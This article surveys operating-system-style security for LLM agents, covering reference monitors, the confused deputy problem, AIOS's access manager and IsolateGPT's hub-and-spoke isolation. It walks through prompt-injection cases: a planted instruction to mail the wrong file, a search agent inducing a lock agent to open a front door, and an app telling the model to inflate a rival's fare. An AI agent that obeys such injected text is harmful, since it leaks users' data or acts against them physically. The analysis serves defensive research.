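# Operating-system-style architectures for LLM agents and their access control

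## Operating-system protection and the places a language model can take in it

An operating system shares a computer's processor, memory, files and network connections among many programs and keeps those programs from interfering with one another. Its privileged core, the kernel, controls the programs' access to these shared resources. Engineers worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to use the same machine at once and not all of them were allowed to access the same data.

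Designers of AI agents have returned to these ideas. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. It can read files, run commands, fetch web pages or send mail on a user's behalf. Many designs put a kernel, isolated processes, permissions or a sandbox (an execution environment that limits the files, network and processes a program can reach) between the model and the accounts it acts on. These protections were designed for programs whose instructions are separate from the data they process. A language model takes in both as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so it is unclear which of these protections still work when the confined program is a model.

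### How an operating system protects resources

Isolation begins in hardware. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) builds it up from a single register that holds two numbers, the lowest memory address a program may use and the count of addresses beyond it. Circuitry checks every memory reference against these numbers and blocks any outside the range. A program that could change the numbers could give itself access to other memory, so the processor allows changes to the register only when a "privileged state bit" is on. Only one program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. An ordinary program can turn it on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point.

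The supervisor is now called the kernel. A processor is in kernel mode when the bit is on and in user mode when it is off. Many processors number their privilege levels as rings, with the kernel in ring 0. The controlled jump is now called a system call, a fixed request by which a program asks the kernel to do something. A process is a running program with its own walled-off memory. It can do any computation within that memory, but to open a file or contact another machine it has to make a system call, which the kernel can check.

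To make this check, the kernel needs a record of who may do what. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes this record as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a process), a column for each object (a file, a device, another process) and the permitted operations in each cell. Most cells are empty, so real systems store either the columns or the rows. A column stored with a file is called an access-control list, and it makes it easy to see who can use that file. A capability list is a row stored with a process. It lists everything the process may use, so it makes it easy to see how much harm the process could do.

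Under access-control lists, a program requests a resource by name, and the kernel looks up whether the requester has rights to it. Under a capability system, the program presents a capability, an unforgeable token that both names the resource and grants a specific right to use it, so holding the token is enough to authorize that use.

Systems also differ in who may edit the record. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who else may use it, and so can any program the owner runs. This works while every program is benign, but a malicious program can give away the owner's private key by granting access to it, without breaking a rule. Analysis cannot reliably rule this out in advance, because in systems where one operation can both create an object and grant rights over it, whether some later sequence of grants will leak access is undecidable in general.

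Under mandatory access control, administrators set rules that users and their programs cannot change. The rules define labels such as "secret" or "untrusted", which labelled processes may read or write which labelled files, and how labels may change. One such policy, the low-water mark, relabels a trusted file as untrusted as soon as an untrusted process writes to it. Labels that travel with data in this way make information-flow control possible, which restricts where data may go after a program has legitimately read it. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of only a few incomplete attempts at information-flow control. One of these, the ADEPT system, labelled every output file with the highest classification of anything the program had read.

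### Design principles and the reference monitor

Because nobody in 1975 knew how to build a large system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder instead offered eight design principles, meant more as warnings than as absolute rules. Agent designs rely mostly on four of them.

Least privilege gives each program and user only the authority that the job at hand needs. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs to inspect when someone has misused a privilege. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that it should reuse the result of an earlier check only with caution, since the requester's authority may have changed.

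Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses whatever no rule permits. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake in a rule that grants access shuts out someone entitled to it, who then complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that denies access lets in someone who should have been refused, and perhaps nobody notices. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part of the system small and simple. Ordinary use never exercises improper access paths, so errors there surface only if someone inspects the code line by line, which is feasible only for a small design. Their list also includes psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. This principle is relevant to any agent that stops to ask its user for approval.

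Three years earlier the US Air Force had commissioned a study of a harder case: users with different security clearances on one machine, any of whom might be hostile and able to run programs of their own. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed what he called a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. He set three requirements:

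- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that its target can alter is no check.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can vouch for. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

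Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial Honeywell machine and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user program to its own memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that confinement switched off when it did work for a user, so the check was not always in force. The whole operating system could not serve as the reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. The trusted computing base is the later term for everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold, and Anderson's third requirement amounts to keeping it small.

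In the same study, Anderson was sceptical of testing by attack. The Air Force already used "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into a system, and every such effort known to the panel had succeeded. Anderson observed that a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. The same caution applies to the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve their goal, which researchers usually use to score agent defences.

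### Splitting authority, and misusing it

Some programs, such as the widely used remote-login server OpenSSH, need great authority and must also handle input from strangers. OpenSSH needs superuser rights, which allow anything on the machine, to verify passwords and open terminals, and it takes in network traffic from people who have not yet logged in. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, divided it into two processes. An unprivileged child handles all the traffic and has no access to the file system before login. A privileged parent, the monitor, accepts only the child's requests that are on a short list, which changes with the stage of the login. For instance, the child can request a digital signature but never receives the signing key. If the child makes a request that the current stage does not allow, the monitor shuts down.

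This is privilege separation, which means splitting a program so that the part handling untrusted input holds little authority. In OpenSSH it left about 68% of the code, libraries included, running without privilege, and login took less than 1% longer. Provos and colleagues reviewed five known flaws in OpenSSH and its libraries and concluded that the split would have contained all of them. But after login the child process runs with all the user's rights, because the user needs them to work, and anyone who takes over the process then can do whatever the user could. An agent that works in its user's own account has these rights from the start.

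A program can also misuse its authority when no one has taken it over. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had a licence to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

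The system checked every access in this story and followed its rules each time. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of the user who ran it, with no way to specify which one a particular write relied on. Tymshare's engineers added a system call for switching between the two, but then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, the user would give it another for the debugging output, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. The story gave its name to a class of faults in which a program, the confused deputy, is induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

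### The agent loop and prompt injection

A small task can show where an agent is exposed. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the latest message, find the report it requests in a cloud drive, and send it. The message requests a report, but it also contains an outsider's instruction to send a different file somewhere else.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such an agent runs. The model only produces text. A harness, which is ordinary software, assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. The harness starts a list with the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, anything relevant from memory, and the user's request. It passes the list to the model, which returns a structured request to read the newest message. The harness runs that tool, appends the result to the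 list and passes the whole list back to the model. In the next rounds, the agent finds the report on the drive, opens it and sends it. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.

In the notation of Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, the action at step t is a sample from the model:

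a(t) ~ f( · | p, Tr(t−1), M(t) )

Here p is the user's request, Tr(t−1) is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and M(t) is the agent's memory. The outsider's sentence enters Tr in the result of the first tool call and influences every later action, along with everything else in the record.

If the model acts on that sentence, the result is a prompt injection, in which the model follows text in its input as an instruction although the text's author has no authority to give one. Siu and colleagues insist that wording alone cannot identify an injection, since the same sentence would be a proper order if the user had typed it. They define an indirect injection, which arrives through material the agent reads, as a case where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The report task shows why both conditions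 are necessary. The user has told the agent to do something that the message asks for, so the agent could not complete the task if the harness made it ignore every request in the message.

Conventional computers have faced a version of this problem. They keep code and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to supply data that the machine would run as code. Over about three decades, engineers added several layers of defence. One is the no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory so that the processor will not run anything stored there. The equivalent in databases is the prepared statement, which fixes the command before the user's input arrives.

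A model's context, the text it receives at each step, has no such mark. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, locate the reason in the architecture. The model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and a given token becomes the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The model then combines information across positions by a step called attention. At a position c that matters for the next tool call, attention computes a weighted sum over the positions j that came before:

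h(c) = Σ α(c,j) W h(j) over trusted j + Σ α(c,j) W h(j) over untrusted j

The weights α measure learned relevance, and W is a learned matrix. The standard architecture does not force the weights on untrusted text to zero, and once the two sums are merged into one vector, there is no record of which part came from which source. Delimiters and role labels do not change this, because they are either more tokens in the same stream or signals of position.

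Pant and colleagues also ask how well any test could recover the origin of a vector. If trusted and untrusted origins are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when the two populations of vectors never overlap and 0 when they are identical. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible test still errs in one case in a hundred. The initial vectors certainly overlap, since instructions and data use the same words, but overlap is an assumption for the later vectors, which also carry context. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee but does not show how often a trained model errs. It also does not cover designs in which a policy engine outside the model decides on tool calls.

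Attackers search for inputs that cause failures, so a low error rate is less reassuring than it would be if inputs were random. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an automated optimiser finds such inputs easily when the separation between instructions and data is only probabilistic. Even a perfect separation would not determine which instructions an agent should follow, because agents often ought to follow instructions they find in a tool's description or in an add-on the user has installed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three US universities and elsewhere, therefore calls for a deterministic mechanism that decides when following such an instruction is safe.

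In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre returns to Hardy's term, calling the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises using safeguards that contain no model to limit what the system can do. He also cites a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. This is close to the low-water mark, applied to a running agent instead of a file. In the report task, the rule would stop both the outsider's file and the requested report from leaving, since the sender of the message has no access to the user's drive.

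### Where the model can sit

To put the checks outside the model, a designer has to decide which part of the operating system the model corresponds to. Designs and analyses differ on this, and the choice determines what can stop the model from accessing a file it should not.

A language model can take the kernel's role, with its context as main memory and the tools as peripherals. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Andrej Karpathy's sketch of an "LLM OS" and to a position paper by researchers associated with AIOS, a research system that schedules agents and checks their access by group. If the model also decides which accesses to allow, it must itself meet Anderson's three requirements, including being small enough to verify.

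A language model can also take the more modest role of a processor core. A processor carries out each instruction regardless of who wrote it, and the circuitry and kernel around it provide protection. In this role, the model only produces the next operation, while a kernel of ordinary software schedules the work and checks each request. Li and colleagues treat the model and its context as the processor in their analysis and examine only the software around them. The comparison is imperfect because a conventional kernel can identify which process was running when a request arrived, and therefore who is accountable for it. When a model has read both the user's request and the outsider's sentence, its next operation carries no record of which one led to it.

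The model can also take the place of an untrusted user or process. Pirch and colleagues draw an analogy in which the model is the user, the agent's runtime software is the kernel and tools are system calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise treats the model the way an operating system treats a process, without assuming that it behaves well. The host system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor make up the trusted computing base, which has to withstand any request the model makes, just as a kernel has to withstand arbitrary system calls from a hostile program.

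The hard part is writing the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps, whose developers know what the app is for and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change as the work proceeds. The agent needs permission to read the drive and send files to produce the requested report, but the same permission also covers the outsider's file. To tell the two apart, a check has to look at the file and recipient named in the call, or at where those names came from.

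Most coding agents on developers' machines run as ordinary processes on the host, and the model is one part of the agent. Li and colleagues say that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. Their phrase "ring 0" is figurative, since the agent is a user-mode program and the host's kernel still checks its system calls. But the kernel checks them against the user's rights, and the agent has no lower privilege level for text from strangers. In the report task, the agent's process belongs to the user and opens files and network connections that the user may open. The machine's access matrix has no row for the outsider. A sandbox around the process can block access to the second file, but only if someone knew before the task began that the agent would not need it.

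## AIOS: a kernel that schedules agents and checks access by group

*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps*, a 2023 position paper by Ge and colleagues, proposes an operating system whose kernel is a language model. It pairs the parts of a computer with the parts of an agent system. The context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, serves as main memory. External storage is the file system, hardware tools are the peripheral devices, software tools are the programming libraries, and the user's prompts are the commands. Agents are the applications, and people can write them in ordinary language. If the access rules are also kept in the context window, they are as exposed to prompt injection as the user's commands.

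MemGPT, also from 2023, borrows virtual memory from operating systems. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) explain the parallel in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*. An operating system divides a program's memory into pages, keeps some in fast memory and the rest on disk, and loads a missing page when the program needs it, so the program can use more memory than the machine has. An agent's history and reference material similarly outgrow its context window, and MemGPT manages the window much as an operating system manages fast memory. Virtual memory also isolates programs, because each process has its own page table and cannot address another's pages. The parallel with MemGPT covers only the shortage of space, since stored text that returns to the window is not isolated from the other text there.

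*AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) moved the kernel out of the model and into ordinary software. The team, based at Rutgers University and including Ge, gave the model the smaller role of a "core", by analogy with processor cores. A core can be a model on the user's own machine or a commercial one reached over the internet, and the kernel uses the same interface for both. A core only generates text for requests that the kernel sends it, although Lin and colleagues count AIOS among the designs that make the model the kernel. Their own proposal recommends much the same division between the model's computation and the deterministic software that controls it.

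### One request through the kernel

AIOS has an application layer for the agents, a kernel layer and a hardware layer. The kernel layer contains the host machine's usual kernel and the AIOS kernel. The AIOS kernel runs on top of the host's kernel and, like any other program, uses the host's system calls to reach the disk or the graphics processor (GPU).

Mei and colleagues give the example of a request to find out whether it will rain at the destination of flight UA057. Suppose an LLM travel agent makes this request. The developer builds the agent with a software development kit (SDK), a library of functions for sending requests to the kernel. The agent fills in a query with the messages for the model, the available tools and the type of action (a chat, a tool call or a file operation).

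The AIOS kernel breaks the query into system calls. `llm_generate` sends a prompt to a model, `tool_run` runs a tool, and nine others handle memory and storage. Each system call becomes a thread, a part of a program that can run independently of the other parts. The thread records the agent's name and the request, then waits its turn.

The scheduler decides when each call runs. It keeps separate queues for the models, memory, storage and tools, so a tool can run for one agent while the model works on another agent's prompt. Under first-in-first-out scheduling, calls run in the order they arrive, so a long call delays those behind it. Under round robin, the scheduler cycles through the waiting calls and gives each a slice of time.

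Round robin can stop a model halfway through an answer, so the context manager saves a snapshot of the unfinished work and restores it on the call's next turn. It can save only the text generated so far for a closed commercial model, but for an open model it can also save the tree of candidate continuations that the model has been scoring. If the time slice ends before the first token appears, the manager saves the intermediate results from processing the prompt. The travel agent's call resumes where it stopped and ends with a request to search for the weather in Paris.

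The tool manager then loads the search tool and checks that the parameters have the right form. Some tools allow only a limited number of uses at once, so the manager keeps count of what is running. If the search tool has reached its limit, the manager moves on to the next request in the queue that can run without a conflict.

Each agent's conversation and tool results go into a fixed-size memory block that fits in the model's context window. When the block is 80% full (the operator can change this threshold), the memory manager moves the least recently used items to disk. The code listing in the paper's appendix instead applies the limit to the total number of items held by all agents. When the total exceeds the limit, the items moved to disk are those of whichever agent is writing. An agent that stores many items could therefore cause the items of an agent that stores few to be moved to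 disk.

The tool manager checks that parameters are well formed and that the tool is free, which keeps the system running smoothly. It does not check whether the agent should be using that tool, or whether the user or a web page prompted the agent to use it.

Hardware forces ordinary programs to go through a conventional kernel, but it does not force agents to go through the AIOS kernel. Mei and colleagues write that the SDK keeps agents from manipulating system resources directly. But an agent is also a program on the host and can make the host's system calls itself. The paper's diagram of the SDK omits, for simplicity, the queries that agents send directly to the host's kernel.

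AIOS supplies adapters for agents written with other frameworks, such as AutoGen and MetaGPT. The adapters replace the framework's functions for calling models and tools with AIOS functions, so the scheduler can manage existing agents without changes to their code. They do not stop a program from calling models and tools directly. An operator would have to block those direct calls by other means to meet Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the access check.

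One such means is to run the kernel and the agents on separate machines. The README of the AIOS project describes this mode, in which the agents' machine needs only the SDK. The keys for commercial models can then stay in a configuration file on the kernel's machine, and an agent without its own keys has to go through the kernel to use those models.

### What the access manager checks

The access manager handles permissions in AIOS. It offers two system calls, `check_access` and `ask_permission`, which bypass the scheduler's queues.

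The first one protects agents' data from other agents. The access manager keeps a table that maps each agent's ID to a privilege group. In the code, the group stored under agent t is the list of agents that may use t's data, and a function called `add_privilege` puts an agent on that list. When a source agent s asks for data belonging to a target agent t, the rule is to allow the request only if

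s ∈ G(t)

where G(t) is the group stored under t. This is an access-control list kept for each owner of data. It works in one direction, so a calendar agent that admits a travel agent to its group gains no access to the travel agent's data.

Mei and colleagues describe the access manager as controlling both read and write permissions, but `check_access` receives only the two agents' IDs. It has no argument for the operation or the item requested, so it returns the same result whether the travel agent tries to read one log entry or change the calendar agent's entire memory. Least privilege would require the check to distinguish between these requests.

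The function as printed in the appendix also has an error. It looks up the caller's entry in the table instead of the target's, so it tests whether s ∈ G(s). The comment above the code describes the intended rule, so the error may exist only in the printed listing. If run as printed, the function would ignore the target, and an agent that belonged to its own group would pass the check for every other agent's data. An agent without an entry would cause the program to fail. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for keeping protective code small so that readers can find mistakes like this one, which is easy to see because the function is only a few lines long.

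Complete mediation also requires the kernel to call `check_access` at every access to memory or storage. Mei and colleagues state that the access manager checks the table before a request proceeds, but in the printed listings neither the memory manager nor the storage manager calls the function. The function for reading memory takes an agent ID and a record ID and returns the matching record, whichever agent made the call. The listings are simplified, and the running system may make the check elsewhere, but the paper does not show it.

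The second system call, `ask_permission`, asks the user to confirm an operation that cannot be undone. Mei and colleagues give deletion, overwriting and changes of privilege as examples. The function treats any answer other than "yes" as a refusal, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. It receives the agent's ID and the name of the operation, but the prompt in the printed code shows neither and only asks the user to confirm. A user running several agents would have to guess which agent had requested which operation, and people who cannot tell what they are approving may well get used to answering yes.

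The two calls cover agents' access to one another's data and a class of destructive operations. They do not determine which agent may use which tool, or which of the user's files and accounts a tool may access on an agent's behalf. The listing for `tool_run` uses the tool's name and parameters but not the agent's identity.

In the report task from the previous section, AIOS's checks would not stop an agent from following the outsider's instruction to send a different file. The agent would fetch and send that file with the same drive and mail tools it uses for the report. No other agent's data is involved, so `check_access` does not apply. Sending a file to a stranger is as hard to undo as deleting it, but Mei and colleagues do not name it among the operations that need confirmation. The tool manager would also allow the calls, because the parameters are valid and the tools are free.

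### What the measurements cover

Mei and colleagues tested whether agents complete as many tasks on AIOS as without it, how fast the system serves them, and how its performance changes as the number of agents grows.

For the first question, they ran agents from five frameworks on four benchmarks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the language model. No framework did worse on AIOS in any reported comparison, and several did slightly better. Agents built with ReAct, a framework that alternates reasoning with actions, solved 50.6% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems with AIOS and 48.8% without it, a difference of three problems. On GAIA, whose tasks require tools, AutoGen agents went from 7.3% to 9.7%. Mei and colleagues credit the programming gains to the more structured prompts that AIOS adds, and the GAIA gains to its tool manager, which catches malformed calls and prevents conflicts.

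The speed tests used a machine with scarce resources. A single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory ran one open model, which could process only one prompt at a time, while up to 250 agents ran concurrently. The most detailed comparison used ReAct agents on HumanEval, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8b as the model:

| Scheduling | Total time (minutes) | Average wait (minutes) | 90th-percentile wait (minutes) |
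|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AIOS | 152.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| First-in-first-out | 74.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Round robin | 77.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

AIOS roughly halved the total time and cut the average wait by about two thirds. Round robin was slightly slower overall than first-in-first-out, because saving and restoring contexts takes time. Its 90th-percentile wait (the time that nine in ten waits stay below) was shorter, because calls that arrived late no longer had to wait for every earlier call to finish. Across the frameworks, the largest gain in throughput (system calls completed per second) was 2.1-fold, for agents built with Reflexion.

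These gains depend heavily on the baseline, in which agents sent their prompts to the GPU without coordination. When a prompt did not fit into the GPU's memory, the attempt failed, the system released the memory, and the agent tried again until it succeeded. Mei and colleagues attribute the higher throughput to the scheduler, which avoids these failed attempts by holding back prompts that the GPU cannot yet take. Any queue in front of the model would avoid many of them, and the simplest scheduler in the test had the shortest total time. The comparison does not include a plain queue without the rest of AIOS, so it cannot show how much the other parts of the kernel contribute. A commercial model service that accepts many requests at once would have a different bottleneck.

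The advantage of AIOS grew with the number of agents. Mei and colleagues increased the number from 250 to 2,000, repeating the HumanEval problems so that every agent had work. Total time and average wait rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents with AIOS, and faster than that without it.

The paper's experiments do not test security. No agent tries to read another agent's memory without permission, and no tool returns text with a planted instruction. Mei and colleagues also did not measure how often `ask_permission` interrupts a user, or whether users notice a harmful request when it does.

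The closest thing to a security benefit in these results is protection against one agent monopolizing the model. Mei and colleagues give this as a reason for having a scheduler, since an agent that sends excessive requests can keep all the others waiting. But the agents in the tests did similar work, and none tried to flood the system. Round robin in AIOS also divides time among system calls rather than agents. Without a separate limit, which the paper does not describe, an agent that submits ten calls would get about ten times as many slices as an agent that submits one.

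### A trusted agent as a confused deputy

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the AIOS project, looks for actions that go beyond the minimum a user's request requires. One of its cases tests AutoGen agents running on AIOS in a household against a hostile participant.

A trusted agent in this household had the tool that opens the front door's smart lock. The user installed a third-party web-search application with its own search agent, whose instructions were written by the application's author and hidden from the user. The search agent had a search tool and no access to the lock tool. However, AutoGen's broadcast scheme delivers each agent's messages to all the others, and the system did not establish whether the user had authorized a request from another agent. When the user asked for a web search, the search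 agent sent a request to open the door, and the lock agent opened it.

This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with a language model in place of the compiler. Ji and colleagues found that even a benign search agent can pass on the same request after reading a web page with a planted instruction, so vetting agents before installation would not be enough. They also carried out such attacks against AutoGen without AIOS, and against AIOS with MetaGPT, where agents send messages to each other directly instead of broadcasting them. These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often a given model would comply, because they do not include a success rate.

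Ji and colleagues do not discuss the AIOS access manager, but its rule, as Mei and colleagues describe it, would not have stopped the attack. Group membership determines whether the search agent may read or change the lock agent's data, such as its history or tool logs. The attack did not require that access, because the search agent only sent a message over a channel meant for agents to ask each other for help.

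Extending the groups to tools would not help either. The lock agent made the call that opened the door, and any sensible list of agents allowed to open the door has to include it. The kernel would therefore approve the call, as Hardy's operating system approved the compiler's write.

Groups could instead decide which agents may message which others. This would protect the lock from a newly installed search agent that has no reason to contact it, but it would give less protection where the user wants two agents to cooperate. For example, a calendar agent might have to ask the lock agent to let in an expected visitor, so it would need to be in the lock agent's group. It would still be in that group after reading an invitation with a planted instruction. Membership stays the same from one request to the next, even though the authority behind each request can differ.

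To tell these requests apart, a check would need more than the name of the last agent in the chain. Under Hardy's remedy, the search agent would have to pass along a capability for the front door, which it doesn't have. Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which tracks information from agent to agent and applies mandatory rules to the whole path. The user confirmation in AIOS might also have helped, if it covered opening doors and the prompt identified the door and the agent behind the request.

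### Access control in the current release

The latest AIOS release named in the project's README is version 0.2.2, from March 2025. Its change list includes locks on file operations, a new memory system and fixes for context switching, but nothing on access control.

The technical documentation has little on the access manager. AIOS's *Overview* describes the model cores and the managers for context, memory, storage and tools, but not the access manager. AIOS's *Kernel API Reference* lists the requests for setting up these components and for submitting an agent, and none of them concerns groups or permissions. Its example requests carry no credentials, and the submitter fills in the agent's ID. Complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which an ID supplied by the requester does not provide.

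A check on origins would also require the system to record them. According to AIOS's *Syscalls*, a system call records the agent's name, the query, a source and a target, a priority and several time values. It has no field for a permission or for the origin of the text that led to the request. In the household case, the record of the call that opened the door could therefore name the lock agent without showing that the search agent had asked for it.

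The README describes a stronger barrier for agents that operate a whole computer. The tool manager can run them in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and programs. The virtual machine is optional, but the developers strongly recommend it. It limits what an agent can reach on the host, but it does not determine which messages from other agents the agent should follow. The README also lists user accounts and a data privacy mechanism as features still in progress.

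The documentation's permissions page, AIOS's *Access*, was still unfinished in November 2026. It repeats the paper's account of privilege groups and user confirmation, but describes them as features the access manager "aims to provide" and notes that the manager is "still under development". It also describes two planned access-control lists for each agent, both marked "TBD". AIOS would create a dynamic list when an agent starts and update it as other agents come and go. It would create a static list when the user installs the agent, and afterwards only the agent's developer could change it. In Ji and colleagues' case of the search application, the user has reason to distrust that developer. A static list could restrain such an agent only if someone other than the developer had to approve its contents.

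## IsolateGPT: a separate process for each application

The agents in the household test of AIOS had separate tools but could still give each other orders. Applications inside a chat assistant are even less separated, because one model reads all their text in a single context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) aims to separate them the way a modern browser separates websites, by running each one in its own process.

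An application (or app) for an LLM assistant consists of a plain-language description of its functions and, usually, some web addresses for sending it requests. The assistant loads its apps' descriptions into the model's context, along with the conversation so far and whatever the apps return. The model then selects which app to call and what data to send it. Nothing in the context stops one app's text from changing how the model uses another app. For example, a ride-hailing app's text can include an instruction to overstate a competitor's fare.

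Harm can occur even without an attacker. For example, a travel app may ask for "personal data" and receive the medical history that the user gave to a clinic-booking app, because the request is vague enough to include it.

Wu and colleagues trust the model and the system that hosts it, but not the apps or the content that apps process. They want to keep an app, or hostile content that reaches one, from controlling other apps or stealing their data. They do not try to prevent compromise within a single app. If a malicious email takes over the mail app, the design is meant to keep the damage from spreading to the user's cloud drive.

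### The hub and the spokes

IsolateGPT, whose code also goes by the name SecGPT, has a central process called the hub and a further process, called a spoke, for each app in use. Wu and colleagues compare the hub to an operating system's kernel. It has three parts:

- The operator is ordinary software that follows a fixed sequence of steps and passes messages between the other parts.
- The planner is a language model that chooses the apps for a request.
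- The memory keeps a record of the user's conversations across all apps.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to email a report stored in a cloud drive. The hub's operator gives the planner this request, along with the earlier conversation and descriptions of the available apps. The planner picks the mail app as the primary app and the drive app as a secondary one that may be needed. With the user's permission, the operator starts a spoke for the mail app and sends it the request and any data it needs from memory.

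The spoke has its own operator, memory and instance of a language model, which plans the steps and carries them out. Each instance has a separate context, but different instances can use the same model. Wu and colleagues ran the whole system on OpenAI's GPT-4 in their tests. The spoke must get the user's explicit consent before it does anything irreversible, such as sending the email.

The host's kernel enforces the isolation between processes. The Linux feature seccomp restricts which system calls a spoke may make, and resource limits cap its processor time, memory and file sizes. An app can send network requests only to its own root domain. In AIOS, an agent could bypass the access checks by making system calls directly to the host, but in IsolateGPT the host prevents this.

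Some requests, such as comparing two fares, need several apps that have no reason to exchange data. For these, the hub starts a "vanilla" spoke, which has a model but no app, to collect and combine the apps' answers.

Wu and colleagues kept language models out of the operators so that text from an app could not manipulate an operator into breaking the rules. The planner lacks this protection because it is a language model and reads the apps' descriptions. Its plan determines which apps run and which later requests the hub treats as suspicious, so the planner is part of the trusted computing base, even though nobody can verify a language model in the way Anderson required of a reference monitor.

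### Six steps between two apps

The mail app cannot contact the drive app directly, or even find out whether the user has installed it. Each spoke receives only a general list of functions that apps in the store offer. To get the report, the mail spoke has to go through the hub:

1. The mail spoke's operator asks the hub for a function, in this case fetching a file. The user must consent.
2. The hub's operator replies with the required formats for the request and the response, and a temporary identifier for the spoke that will do the work.
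3. The mail spoke's model helps to write the request in that format, and its operator sends it to the hub. The user must consent again.
4. The hub's operator relays the request to the drive spoke, whose operator checks the format and passes the message to its own model.
5. The drive spoke's model uses the app to get the file, and its operator sends the response to the hub. The user must consent a third time.
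6. The hub's operator relays the response to the mail spoke, whose operator checks the format and gives the content to its model.

The temporary identifier hides the other app's name and prevents an app from faking a collaboration that the hub never set up. The formats specify a function and the type of data each message may contain. Operators discard malformed messages without involving the user, and they could also check dates, whole numbers and web addresses automatically. They cannot check free text this way, so the user has to read it and decide.

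The hub compares each request with the planner's original plan, and the permission dialog shows a warning if the plan did not include the collaboration. The user can grant permission once, for a session, or permanently, but cannot grant permanent permission for irreversible actions.

This check works well against an app that asks for something unrelated to the task. It would help less in the report task from the earlier sections, where the outsider's instruction also asks for a file from the drive. The plan already has the mail app using the drive, so a request for the wrong file would match the plan and probably carry no warning, and the user would have to notice the file's name. A permanent permission covers all interactions between two spokes, much as group membership does in AIOS. After granting one, the user could notice the wrong file only when the email was about to be sent.

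### The designers' tests

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a version they built with the same features but no isolation. They took 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that places hostile instructions in the results of tool calls, and added 544 attempts to steal data from the system's memory. Against VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the 1,598 attacks succeeded. Attempts by one app to steal another's data succeeded most often, 33% to 36% of the time. Many of the other attacks failed because GPT-4 detected the planted instructions and refused to follow them.

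IsolateGPT reports that 7.6% of attacks got as far as a permission dialog, which showed a warning every time. Whether those attacks would have succeeded depends on the user's answer, and the instructions for reproducing the study assume that users refuse whenever they see a warning. The test contained only attacks, so it did not measure how often legitimate requests would trigger the same warning.

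Four case studies show more clearly which part of the protection comes from isolation. In the first, one ride-hailing app contained an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare. VanillaGPT followed it, but in IsolateGPT the instruction stayed in that app's spoke and neither fare changed. In another, a fiction-writing app instructed the model to be imaginative and a diagnosis app instructed it to be factual. VanillaGPT answered a question about symptoms by mixing fiction with diagnosis, while IsolateGPT ran only the diagnosis app.

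In the other two cases, separation was not enough. A hostile email led VanillaGPT to send a sensitive document from the user's drive to an attacker, and a travel app received health details it did not need. IsolateGPT prevented both leaks only because the user refused permission. In the travel case, the user then had to enter the booking details by hand.

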